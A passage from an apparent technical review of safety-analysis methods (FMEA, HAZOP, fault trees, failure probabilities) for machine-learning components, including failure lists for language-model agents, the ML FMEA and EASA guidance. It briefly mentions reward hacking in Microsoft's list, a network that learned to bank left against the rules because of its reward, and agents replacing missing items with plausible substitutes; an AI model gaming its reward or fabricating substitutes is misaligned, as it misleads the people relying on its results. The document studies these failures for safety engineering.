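Pavlitska and colleagues chose the ratings by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts, and they call this the main limitation of their work. More experts would help, but rating a limitation is also a problem because severity belongs to an effect, and one limitation can have many effects. A network that generalises badly might miss a child just ahead, or it might confuse two types of truck 200 m away. An analyst who rates the limitation has to pick one of these effects, presumably the worst. Most limitations could lead to a death in some situation, so their severity ratings would then differ little.

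If the analyst instead rated each cause separately for each wrong output, the nine concerns and the six rows of the obstacle classifier's table would give 54 combinations, and those six rows already left out most of the possible confusions.

### Failure lists for language-model agents

A decision-making component may be built on a language model, a network trained to continue text. Developers build an agent by connecting the model to tools such as a database or a web browser and letting it choose one action after another. An agent leaves a step-by-step record of its actions, called a trace, so researchers can list failures by reading the traces of runs that went wrong.

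The best-known list, MAST, appeared in 2025 and covers systems of several agents working together. Its compilers drew fourteen failure modes from hundreds of annotated traces, according to *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026). The modes fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the finished task. A language model then labelled further traces, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the model's labels agreed closely with those of human experts.

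Other lists are based on different sets of runs. *Aegis* (2025) annotates 142 failed traces from three models and records only the first subtask that failed in each. This gets close to the root cause but leaves out any later failure to notice the damage. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) finds four patterns in 900 traces, including replacing a missing item with a plausible substitute. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) combines an analysis of failed runs with earlier lists and sorts failures into reasoning, control flow and action. In *UniACE* (2026), a language model assigns each failed run to one or more of six categories.

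Bug reports are another source. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collects 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 software projects and analyses 385 of them by hand. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) builds a list from 397 failure records in the literature and refines it using 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub.

How a list is compiled limits what it can contain. Traces show the failures of particular models on particular tasks, and closed issues show the failures that somebody reported and dealt with. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* addresses this by deriving a separate list from each system's own traces, and accepting it only if independent annotators apply it consistently to held-out traces. Such a list fits its system well, but developers can't have it until the system has run and failed, and engineers normally want an FMEA while they can still change the design.

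Lists of agent failures also differ in how well they separate causes from failure modes. The fifteen entries in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) include both logical contradictions, which appear in the output, and distribution shift, which is a cause of bad output. *Characterizing Faults* keeps separate lists of fault types, symptoms and root causes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to a conventional worksheet. Its "AI-FMEA" links each failure mode to typical causes, signals that would reveal it, and controls. The causes include organisational ones, such as unclear rules on whom to alert.

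### Three levels of cause in an underwater vehicle

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) separate different kinds of cause by analysing a system on three levels, a method they call HILLS. Their example is an underwater vehicle that must find a docking station and steer into it. A network detects and locates objects in the camera images, and the vehicle plans its path from the result.

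The system level includes the user, the hardware and the transmission of data. The lifecycle level consists mainly of steps in developing the network, such as collecting and labelling data. The third level is inside the network, which Qi and colleagues divide into blocks of layers, each layer being one stage of the calculation. On each level, analysts apply guidewords. Some needed new meanings ("less" once meant too little water and now means too little data), and some are new, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. One row from each level reads:

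| Level | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No action | Erratic path | Camera data briefly missing | Acoustic guidance as a second sensor |
| Lifecycle | Wrong label | Low accuracy | People make mistakes when labelling | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | Wrong feature extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer | Choose a different type of pooling |

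The second and third results are "latent hazards", because a low accuracy score cannot damage a vehicle until the network controls one. The levels also set the order in which analysts work. Misclassification first appears at the system level as a cause of crashes. Some of its remedies depend on how developers trained the network, so analysts go down to the lifecycle level to find them. If the remedies at the upper levels deal with every hazard, analysts can skip the third level.

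Leaving the cause out would often be sensible. A pooling layer condenses neighbouring values into one, so it discards information even when the network's answer is right. Another row lists too few layers as the cause of wrong outputs and more layers as the remedy, but an engineer can tell that a network has too few layers only from its errors. A wrong label, by contrast, is wrong regardless of what the network does with it, and a second person can find it.

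Connecting the levels is harder than separating them. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for a causal link where two levels share a guideword, such as "no" in "no action" and "no localisation". They concede that choosing guidewords is subjective and that the approach works only in the ideal case where analysts choose identical ones.

### Pai's objection to Microsoft's list

In 2019 Microsoft published a list of failure modes in machine learning, and a member of a mailing list for system safety engineers recommended it to the others. Ganesh Pai, who co-wrote the paper on hazard contribution modes the following year, objected in his reply, *Failure Modes in ML* (Pai, 2019). He pointed out that many of the entries were failures of a learned component, but others were failures of the process used to develop it, and that these process failures would be potential causes of the component failures.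 He asked whether it was common to combine the two.

Microsoft's list includes both reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend, and incomplete testing. Reward hacking is a kind of misbehaviour, but incomplete testing does not cause misbehaviour, and an incompletely tested system may behave perfectly well. If both had rows in one FMEA, the analyst could not rate their severity on the same basis and might count one accident twice, once under the misbehaviour and once under the testing that failed to reveal it.

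HILLS answers the objection by putting process errors on their own level. Another answer is to write a separate FMEA for the process.

### The ML FMEA

Factories have long used process FMEAs, whose rows are steps in making a product. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply the method to machine learning, treating the trained network as the product. Most of them work at Torc, and Seifert works at the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They divide development into eleven steps and list several failures for each, with known remedies. The table gives one failure per step.

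| Step | Possible failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Team asks for too little data | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | Rare events missing | Sample varied situations |
| 3. Ingest data | Camera and radar records out of step | Time-stamp the sensor data |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data go unnoticed | Check data against a fixed format |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values | Standardise data cleaning |
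| 6. Train model | Network fits the training data too closely | Compare results across subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | Poor training settings | Search settings systematically |
| 8. Analyse model | Reliance on a single measure | Use several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | Nobody notices falling accuracy | Log predictions and set alerts |
| 10. Validate model | Unrepresentative test set | Test in the real world |
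| 11. Analyse model feedback | No data on results in use | Monitor for distribution shift |

Schmitt and colleagues also provide a worksheet with the steps, failure modes, causes and controls already filled in. Two rows for the fifth step read:

| Column | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Guideword | Missing | Incorrect |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data processing | Insufficient data preprocessing |
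| Cause | Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases | Incorrect normalization or scaling can distort relationships in the data |
| Control | Standardise data cleaning procedures | Automate feature engineering |

The first row could describe a serious error. Suppose a radar tends to drop out in heavy rain and the developers delete every record with a missing radar reading. This removes many of the records made in heavy rain from the training data, and the network may perform badly in rain. A standard cleaning procedure could prevent this if it required developers to check which records they were about to delete.

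The second row fits less well. Suppose the developers trained the network on pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, but the car's software supplies values from 0 to 255, so the inputs are up to 255 times too large. A simple range check would catch this, but automated feature engineering, which generates and evaluates new input variables, might not. The sixth step has a similar mismatch, because the paper's remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm is to tune the settings. *Introducing the ML FMEA*, the slides for the conference talk by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), gives better remedies for that failure, including training several kinds of model and comparing them.

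Pai's objection also applies to these rows. The worksheet's third line is headed "Potential Failure Mode of the ML Model of Interest", but insufficient preprocessing is a failure of a development step. Missing a pedestrian in rain would be a failure mode of the model. The cause entries have a related problem, since "can introduce biases" is an effect. An analyst who wants to trace an error from the data to its effect on the road has to add the missing causal links.

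### Multiplying ratings

Schmitt and colleagues keep the three standard ratings and multiply them to get the risk priority number. Torc's presenters said in the webinar that the severity ratings come from the FMEA of the whole vehicle, and that the risk priority number is a way to estimate which of two defects is riskier.

The product can't reliably do that. The ratings are ordinal, which means that they give an order and nothing more, like the finishing places in a race. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Consider two process errors with invented ratings:

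| Process error | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators leave out wheelchair users | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Team trains on outdated images | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |

The outdated images rank first. Suppose the company numbers its ten levels of occurrence from 2 to 11 instead of from 1 to 10. The levels mean the same as before, and the team's opinion of both errors hasn't changed. But the wheelchair row now scores 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 and the outdated images score 5 × 5 × 4 = 100, which reverses the ranking. The ranking depends on where the numbering starts, so it is not a ranking of risk. The probabilities in a fault tree don't have this problem, because an event with probability 0.002 is twice as likely as one with probability 0.001.

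The car industry has largely stopped multiplying the ratings. According to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a trade guide, the joint American and German handbook of 2019 replaced the product of the ratings with a lookup table called Action Priority because the product had mathematical problems. Such a table lists a priority for each combination of ratings. Schmitt and colleagues cite a later edition of that handbook but still use the product.

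A lookup table would not make the ratings themselves better founded. In a process FMEA, "occurrence" could mean how often annotators make a mistake or how often the finished network errs as a result, and the two can differ greatly. "Detection" is also unclear, since it could mean catching an error before release or only on the road. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, observes that most companies still use FMEA methods designed for hardware, though AI failures depend on context and are often silent.

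### Lessons from use

The 2025 paper was conceptual and left a worked application to future work. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and makes several changes.

They add a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. A team that starts with data requests, as in the original version, has no basis for its severity ratings unless someone else has already done this work. Seifert had made a similar point in the webinar, saying that a team could not use a process FMEA to determine how rigorous its safeguards needed to be, because that requires an analysis of the whole system.

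Another new step covers how developers construct the "ground truth" (the correct answers used in training) or, in reinforcement learning, the reward. The original eleven steps did not include a separate one for labelling, even though Pennar's example of what the method could uncover was a series of annotation errors. The new step matters at least as much for networks that choose actions, because none of the original steps covered reward design. The network that learned to bank left, against the rules of the air, did so because of its reward.

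Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues also wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because teams had found the traditional ones ambiguous when applied to machine learning. They now call the method "proven". The applications show that teams can use it and that using it exposes gaps in the table, but proving that it makes networks safer would require a comparison with similar networks developed without it.

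### What a process FMEA can show

At its best, a completed process FMEA shows that a team considered a list of known errors and took a specific precaution against each. Seifert told the webinar's audience that it was no "silver bullet" for errors nobody has thought of. One decisive precaution, advised by Schmitt and colleagues, is not to let a network go on learning after release, since it would soon differ from the one the team tested. The table is also useful after a failure. If trucks start missing pedestrians in rain, the team can go back through the steps and check what happened to the records collected in rain.

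Paul Schmitt argued more broadly for the method in the webinar, saying that a good process yields a good model. That reasoning is sound in a factory because engineers have specified the product. If a drawing gives a bolt's diameter and a process FMEA has dealt with whatever could make the lathe cut too deep, the bolts will usually match the drawing, and an inspector can measure a few to check. Developers have no such drawing for a network, so they can follow every step correctly and still not know what they have made.

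According to Abrecht and colleagues, two networks can perform equally well by the measure used in training and yet have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious. A team could train a network twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts, and get one that recognises wheelchair users at dusk and one that often misses them. The process FMEA would be identical for both, so Pennar treats it as half of a safety argument, with simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads as the other half. To tell the two networks apart, the team must run them on images of wheelchair users at dusk and count the misses.

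## The view that a network can have a failure probability in a fault tree

The team can divide the number of misses by the number of images to get a miss rate. One network might miss 3 wheelchair users in 1,000 images taken at dusk, while a similar network might miss 90. Some engineers believe that a miss rate such as 0.003 belongs at the bottom of a fault tree, alongside the failure probabilities of the camera and the radar.

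Aircraft engineers have long refused to assign failure probabilities to software. They class software failures as systematic and try to prevent them through careful development. A trained network looks similar, since it is a fixed function that returns the same answer whenever it receives the same image.

### A fixed network and random inputs

The case for a failure probability rests on the inputs. Training settles the network's answer to every possible image in advance, but nobody knows which image will come next. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, turns this into a definition. Write Pr(x) for the probability that input x is the one that arrives, and let 1_f(x) equal 1 if the network f gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

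P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x), summed over all possible inputs x

In words, the failure probability is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. Suppose a network reads speed-limit signs and only five kinds of input ever reach it (the shares are invented):

| Input | Share of inputs | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 0.900 | Right | 0 |
| Dirty sign | 0.060 | Right | 0 |
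| Sign partly covered by snow | 0.030 | Wrong | 0.030 |
| Sign with a sticker on it | 0.009 | Right | 0 |
| Sign of an unfamiliar type | 0.001 | Wrong | 0.001 |

The failure probability is 0.031, so about 3 answers in 100 will be wrong even though no part of the network behaves randomly. Nobody can calculate this probability exactly for real images, but a team can estimate it by testing the network on a random sample of the inputs it will receive.

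In a country without snow, the same network would have a failure probability of about 0.001, so the figure depends on both the network and its surroundings. Supporters can fairly say that this is nothing new, since Boeing's engineers already knew that an aircraft engine's failure rate varies with how hard it is working.

Machine learning researchers call a network's failure probability its generalisation error, which is the average error on inputs the network has not seen before. Pai proves that the two are identical if each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. Engineers can therefore use existing methods for estimating generalisation error to estimate the failure probability.

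The definition holds only for a network that has stopped learning, and only while the mix of inputs stays the same. The probability also needs a unit, such as per image, per sign or per flight, and much of the work in the examples below is converting between these units.

The argument applies equally to ordinary programs, which are also fixed functions with unpredictable inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that testing conventional software on a realistic mix of inputs is an established practice. Safety engineers have needed such testing less for conventional software, because a programmer who finds an error can usually remove it. The developers of a network know that it will still make errors when they release it, and they can count those errors.

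### EASA's qualified acceptance

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, accepts such probabilities, with reservations. Its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, 2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The agency restates the usual rule that only hardware fails at random, but departs from it for learned components. It says companies should draw up a taxonomy of the component's failures and assess each possible failure mode along with the means of detecting it. Where the safety assessment requires numbers, the companies' performance measures should give "a conservative estimation of the probability" of each mode.

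EASA outlines one way to estimate a network's failure probability. A company describes the network's inputs and outputs, lists the failure modes and converts test results into a probability for each. It estimates how much worse the network may do on new data than on the development data, and raises the probabilities by that margin. It then works out how the downstream software changes the probabilities, usually by lowering them. It also looks for operating conditions where errors cluster, so that it can restrict the system there or add another safeguard. It derives the safety requirements from these results.

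The search for clusters is important because, as EASA warns, the estimates are averages over all inputs. A detector that misses 1% of signs overall might miss half of them in low sun. At an airport whose main taxiway faces west, it would then miss far more than 1% of signs each evening.

EASA does not think uncertainty is a reason to leave out failure probabilities. Hardware failure rates are imprecise too, and existing guidance directs engineers to allow for that without compromising safety. But the agency concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. It also will not initially accept learned components that need either of the two highest levels of development rigour in aviation, even if their measured failure probability is low.

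EASA wants companies that duplicate a function for reliability to check that the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated. After approval, companies must keep recording data, partly to check whether the inputs have shifted. EASA suggests rerunning the original safety analysis with these data to see whether the system still meets its targets.

The agency has since issued two drafts. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). In a statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. A network that kept learning would have no fixed set of wrong answers, so Pai's sum would have no fixed value. The regulatory staff of CAE, a maker of flight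 simulators, told Halldale that a company's risk assessment must cover both traditional failure modes and hazards specific to AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would add the specifications to the rules for individual areas of aviation.

In June 2026 the agency also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a person only at a distance or with nobody present (EASA, 2026).

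### A sign detector for a taxiing aircraft

Pai's paper contains a complete calculation from a fault tree to a test plan. The calculation is for a system that warns pilots who are about to taxi past a "No Entry" sign. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a network checks each image for the sign. A simple program then confirms the sign if enough images show it, and a controller triggers the flight warning system to alert the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

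The pilots are supposed to watch for signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. A faulty alert therefore counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 0.001 per flight hour.

The top event of the tree is a malfunction of the alert, which means either a false alert or a missing one. Any one of a fault in the warning system's indication, a random hardware failure or a malfunction of the sign detection is enough to cause it, because there is no backup channel. Following normal practice in aviation, Pai leaves out programming errors in the controller and the warning system. Pai does include the network's errors, as a basic event with a failure probability, and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

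Pai adopts a target of 0.0004 per flight for sign detection and halves it to 0.0002 per taxi operation, because a flight encounters two such signs on average.

The detector gets 12 images in which to find the sign. An aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 m/s, pilots take 3 seconds to react, and the brakes can slow the aircraft by 6 m/s². At top taxi speed, the aircraft covers 46 m while the pilot reacts and 15.43²/(2 × 6) ≈ 20 m while braking. If detection has to start at 85 m, that leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. The detector therefore has to process roughly ten images a second.

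The program confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images show it, in any order. It fails to confirm one if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in any one image, and assume that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of missing seven particular images and catching the other five is p^7 · (1 − p)^5. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the twelve are misses, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 · p^7 · (1 − p)^5. Adding the same kind of term for eight misses, nine and so on gives

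P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This is the binomial formula. Its value reaches the target of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124, so the network may miss the sign in no more than about one image in eight.

Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1. The terms are then:

| Misses in 12 images | Probability if p = 0.1 |
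|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 or more | 0.0000002 |
| Sign not confirmed | 0.0000502 |

The fault tree's target of one failure in 5,000 leads to a requirement that allows the detector to be wrong one time in ten. A network that just meets this requirement would leave about 0.00005 signs unconfirmed per taxi operation, a quarter of the target.

The limit on p depends on the choice of 6 as the threshold. It would fall to about 0.083 if the program needed 7 images to confirm a sign, and rise to about 0.172 if it needed 5. With the lower threshold, though, stray detections would set off more false alerts. Pai considers only journeys on which a sign is present, and acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be".

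One of the ten requirements Pai derives fits badly with the others. It caps the share of misses among the 12 images at 0.187, one standard deviation above the average for p = 0.1, which allows two misses but not three. A network with exactly the permitted miss rate would exceed this cap in about 11% of taxi operations. The program would still confirm the sign in nearly all of those operations, so the cap makes sense as a warning level but not as a limit.

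### How many images the test needs

The team cannot observe p directly. It can only count misses in a sample, and the count may be lucky. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a result that limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. To keep the measured rate within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ, a team needs at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent images. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 0.001. Then n = ln(2000) / (2 × 0.012²), or about 26,400 images. If a network misses exactly 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably no higher than 0.112, and at that rate the binomial formula gives about 0.0001, still only half the target.

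Halving ε quadruples the number of images required. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed. A calculation using the normal distribution would require only about 6,800 images.

The images' independence matters more than either total. Twelve frames from one approach to a sign show nearly the same scene, so they provide little more evidence than a single image. If each approach supplies one image and a flight includes two signs, 26,400 images represent about 13,200 flights. Those flights would also have to cover airports and weather in realistic proportions.

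### What Pai changed from the 2024 analysis

The braking system comes from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues' *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). They set a confirmation threshold of 5 and allowed the network to miss the sign in up to 19% of images. They used the Poisson distribution, a convenient approximation for counting rare events, and acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. Pai finds their justification weak. The choice matters because, at that threshold and miss rate, the binomial formula gives about 0.0004 per sign, twice the target.

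Pai also moves the missing alert within the tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated it as a loss of the alert function, as if the equipment had stopped working. Pai classes it as a malfunction, because the network can miss a sign while the camera, network and warning system are all running normally. An engineer who looked only for equipment that had stopped working could overlook this kind of failure, which is the most typical one for a network.

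The 2024 analysis counted the step that confirms a sign as part of the brake controller. Pai puts it in the learned component, so the 0.0002 target applies to the confirmed sign rather than to a single image.

### Independence between images

Pai acknowledges that the binomial formula's assumption of independent misses is false, because the images form a sequence and the network, which has no memory, always responds to similar images in the same way.

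A stricter target shows how much the result depends on assuming that misses in successive images are independent. According to the formula, a detector that misses one image in fifty would leave fewer than one sign in a billion unconfirmed. Few engineers would believe that, because whatever hid the sign in one image, perhaps glare or a parked truck, is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

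Pai replies that the tree is for setting requirements, not for verifying them. Engineers have to give the network's developers a numerical target before the network exists, and they can calculate one with the binomial formula. When the network is ready, the team must test it on realistic image sequences and may not use the formula to argue that it has met the target.

This is a reasonable division of labour, but it gives the figure of 0.1 only a modest role. Pai says that the requirements meet the target "by construction", which is true only if the misses are independent. If they come in runs, a network can miss exactly one image in ten and still leave far too many signs unconfirmed. Its developers would discover this only by testing against the original target of 0.0002. To show with 99.9% confidence that the detector meets that target, they would need about 34,500 independent approaches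 with no unconfirmed signs. A test of that size may be feasible for a minor failure, but the test needed for a target of one in a billion would not be.

Pai also assumes that p is the same for all 12 images because they come from the same source. The sign is nearly 30% wider in the last image than in the first, so the early images are probably harder.

### Bounds on a network's error

A safety case needs an upper limit on the failure probability as well as a best estimate. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose taking that limit from learning theory and carrying it into the hazard analysis. Such a bound typically has the form

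true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ)

and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here D is the training data and H is the set of functions the network could have learned. The added term allows for the fact that developers chose this function because it did well on these data.

Hoeffding's inequality needs no such term if the team applies it to images not used in training. Pai suggests that the same formula could determine the size of the training set, but it is too optimistic for that purpose, because a network large enough to memorise its training images can have zero measured error on them and still do badly on the road.

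In Kaindl and Kramer's process, a team trains a network, measures its error in controlled experiments and calculates the bound. If the bound is too high, the team adds data, especially unusual cases and near misses, and repeats the process. Once the bound is low enough, engineers use it to calculate how often the whole system would cause a hazard, and compare this with the highest tolerable rate. Kaindl and Kramer call this more ambitious than the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, which does not require failure probabilities for software.

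They use "error" for one wrong answer and "failure" for a component that can no longer do its job at all. The computer that runs the network can also break down, so the calculation has to include its failure rate. In a fault tree, the network's failure and the computer's failure would be separate basic events under an OR gate.

Kaindl and Kramer admit that their proposal has a statistical weakness. The bounds assume that training data and later inputs come from the same source in the same proportions, and a team that keeps adding rare cases changes those proportions. They therefore describe their use of the theory as partly heuristic, but still consider it more reliable than measured error alone.

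The bounds were a bigger obstacle at the time. Traditional bounds fail for deep networks because such networks can represent so many functions. Newer bounds were still orders of magnitude above the measured error, but they tended to rank networks in the right order, so they can help a team choose between two networks. However, if a network's measured error is 0.01 and the bound is 1 or more, the bound is no use to an engineer with a safety target, because no probability exceeds 1.

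Kaindl and Kramer also want a network to answer only when an input lies within its "applicability domain", an idea from chemical risk assessment. The network should interpolate between its training examples but not extrapolate beyond them. They suggest using different error probabilities for different settings, much as engineers use different hardware failure rates for different temperatures. A car would have one error probability for a Californian highway and another for an old Italian city.

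### From a hazard study to a misclassification rate

Pai took a target from an existing safety assessment, whereas Dong and colleagues describe how to derive one. They apply their method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real land vehicle.

The analysts start with a HAZOP study to identify hazards. They then build a quantitative fault tree to trace each hazard to its root causes, and use it to divide the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle among the components. They can set the acceptable risk by requiring the vehicle to be at least as safe overall as a comparable one without AI, or as a human operator. Dong and colleagues present this as the most practical approach for now and say that nobody should expect definitive answers yet.

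For a classifier, the tree leads to a limit on what they call the probability of misclassification per random input, which is the same quantity as Pai's sum. Estimating it requires an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. They also estimate what share of each small region of similar inputs the network gets wrong. The average of these shares, weighted by how often the vehicle will encounter each region, gives the overall probability.

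The arithmetic is easier to see with three large regions in place of very many small ones (the numbers are invented):

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Share misclassified | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Murky water | 0.09 | 0.020 | 0.0018 |
| Murky water and failing light | 0.01 | 0.300 | 0.0030 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.0057 |

The rarest conditions contribute more than half of the total. If their true share is 2%, higher than the analyst estimated, the failure probability rises by about half even though the network has not changed. An ordinary test set of 1,000 images would include only about ten from these conditions, too few to measure their failure probability of 0.300 with any precision.

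Examining regions gives more information from each test image. Networks are often brittle, so a test that checks only the original image can miss wrong answers to slightly altered versions of it. Much of the earlier research was about whether a region contains any misclassified input. Dong and colleagues prefer to know what proportion of the region is misclassified, because every practical application accepts some risk and no team can expect to eliminate every bad input.

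Dong and colleagues treat reliability and safety as the same statistical problem, with the same estimation method whether the analyst counts all misclassifications or only dangerous ones. Reliability and safety differ in which outputs count as failures in the fault tree, and the analyst needs the effect columns of an FMEA to identify those outputs.

### A rover with weaknesses in its fault tree

An engineer can also put a network in a fault tree without assigning it a failure probability. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, by Zeller at Siemens, does this with component fault trees, which engineers assemble from one piece per component. Each piece connects the failures that can reach the component's inputs to the failures visible at its outputs. Different specialists can write the pieces and reuse them in other projects.

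Zeller's version, the component fault and deficiency tree, adds a new kind of event called a deficiency. A deficiency is a weakness in a component together with a condition that triggers it, such as a detector that performs badly in low light being used on a drive at dusk. The detector has not broken, but the combination can lead to the same accident as a broken camera, so both go into one tree.

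The case study is a small rover called PANORover, which brakes to avoid collisions. It measures distance with ultrasonic sensors, finds pedestrians in camera images with a neural network, and combines the results in another component. The analysts considered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. They wrote a tree for every component from the brakes back to the sensors, then looked for the minimal cut sets. One such set might contain the network's weakness at dusk and a fault in an ultrasonic sensor. If a set contained only the weakness, the designers would know they needed another safeguard.

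Zeller's slides report that no method yet exists for assigning probabilities to deficiencies, and suggest that Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain events affect one another, might help. Pai's definition suggests a simple starting point. If the rover spends 5% of its time at dusk and the detector misses 4% of the pedestrians it encounters at dusk, the deficiency contributes 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 to the probability of missing a pedestrian. Weather records or duty schedules can supply the 5%, and tests on dusk images can supply the 4%.

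For that calculation, the condition and the weakness should be separate events in the tree. Zeller says that modelling them separately is more suitable in some cases. Separate events also show where sensors share a condition, such as heavy rain that disrupts both the camera and the ultrasonic sensors.

### Harmful failures of a decision network

A classifier has failed if it gives the wrong class. For a network that chooses a series of actions, the analyst has to judge the outcome. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) divides outcomes into three groups. In a success, the network completes its task without causing harm. In a task failure, it neither completes the task nor causes harm. Any outcome with harm is a harmful failure, even if the network completed the task. The probabilities of the three groups add up to 1.

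They tested a network they had trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated robot. The robot has to reach a goal between 0 and 50 inches from its base while an obstacle crosses its path at a constant speed. The network moves the robot 5 inches forward or back once a second for 100 seconds. In training, it earned 30 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way.

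A scenario consists of the obstacle's speed (up to 10 inches per second), its starting time (up to 10 seconds) and the goal's position. O'Brien and colleagues drew 100,000 scenarios at random, with every combination equally likely. The network succeeded in 90.35% of them, and had a task failure in 4.18% and a harmful failure in 5.47%.

For a fault tree with a collision as its top event, the right figure is 0.0547. An analyst who counted every unsuccessful run as a failure would enter 0.0965 and overstate the risk by about three quarters. Judging the network only by whether it reached the goal would be worse, because the robot keeps moving for the full 100 seconds, and a run in which it reached the goal and then hit the obstacle would count as a success.

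With 100,000 runs, chance alone should shift the 5.47% by no more than about 0.14 percentage points, but that precision applies only to this mix of scenarios. Every task failure happened when the obstacle moved at 0.8 inches per second or less, because the network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass and ran out of time. Obstacles this slow appeared in 8% of the scenarios, and about half of those scenarios ended in a task failure. Every collision happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. Goals this distant appeared in 23% of the scenarios, and the robot crashed in nearly a quarter of those.

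The clusters are useful for design. Restricting the robot to goals closer than 38 inches would have prevented every collision in the test, but it would also have reduced the robot's range by about a quarter. O'Brien and colleagues instead used the harmful failures to design a safety function. In one example, it reduced such failures by a factor of 700 under the testing conditions, while the network still usually succeeded. For other conditions, they weight the results from each part of the test by how often the robot will face scenarios of that kind, which requires knowing those frequencies before the robot is deployed.

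## The view that a network has no failure rate

In August 2023, the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning was arguing about whether a learned model has failure modes or a failure rate. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, are writing the standard together, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) asked a mailing list of system safety engineers for their opinions. Pai said opinion had split as it had over conventional software, and thought EASA, the European aviation regulator, was contradicting itself by accepting failure rates for learned models while holding that software has none.

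### A fixed list of wrong answers

Engineers who say a network has no failure rate accept the facts behind Pai's formula. The same speed-sign network had a much lower failure probability in a country without snow, so these engineers take the figure to describe the roads. In their view, the network itself has only a fixed set of inputs that it gets wrong.

Hardware failure rates also depend on surroundings, but a corroded connector and a misread sign differ in ways that affect how the failure rate can be used. Replacing the connector with an identical new one repairs the car, whereas a fresh copy of the network misreads the same sign. Two connectors in parallel rarely fail on the same journey, but two copies of the network that receive the same image always fail together.

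Network and connector failures are also distributed differently across a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each make one journey a day, with a failure probability of 0.001 per journey. If the failures come from connectors, about one car fails each day. If they come from the network, all the cars might run for 999 days without an error, then all misread a new type of sign on the thousandth. The average is the same, but a company that planned for one failure a day would be unprepared for 1,000.

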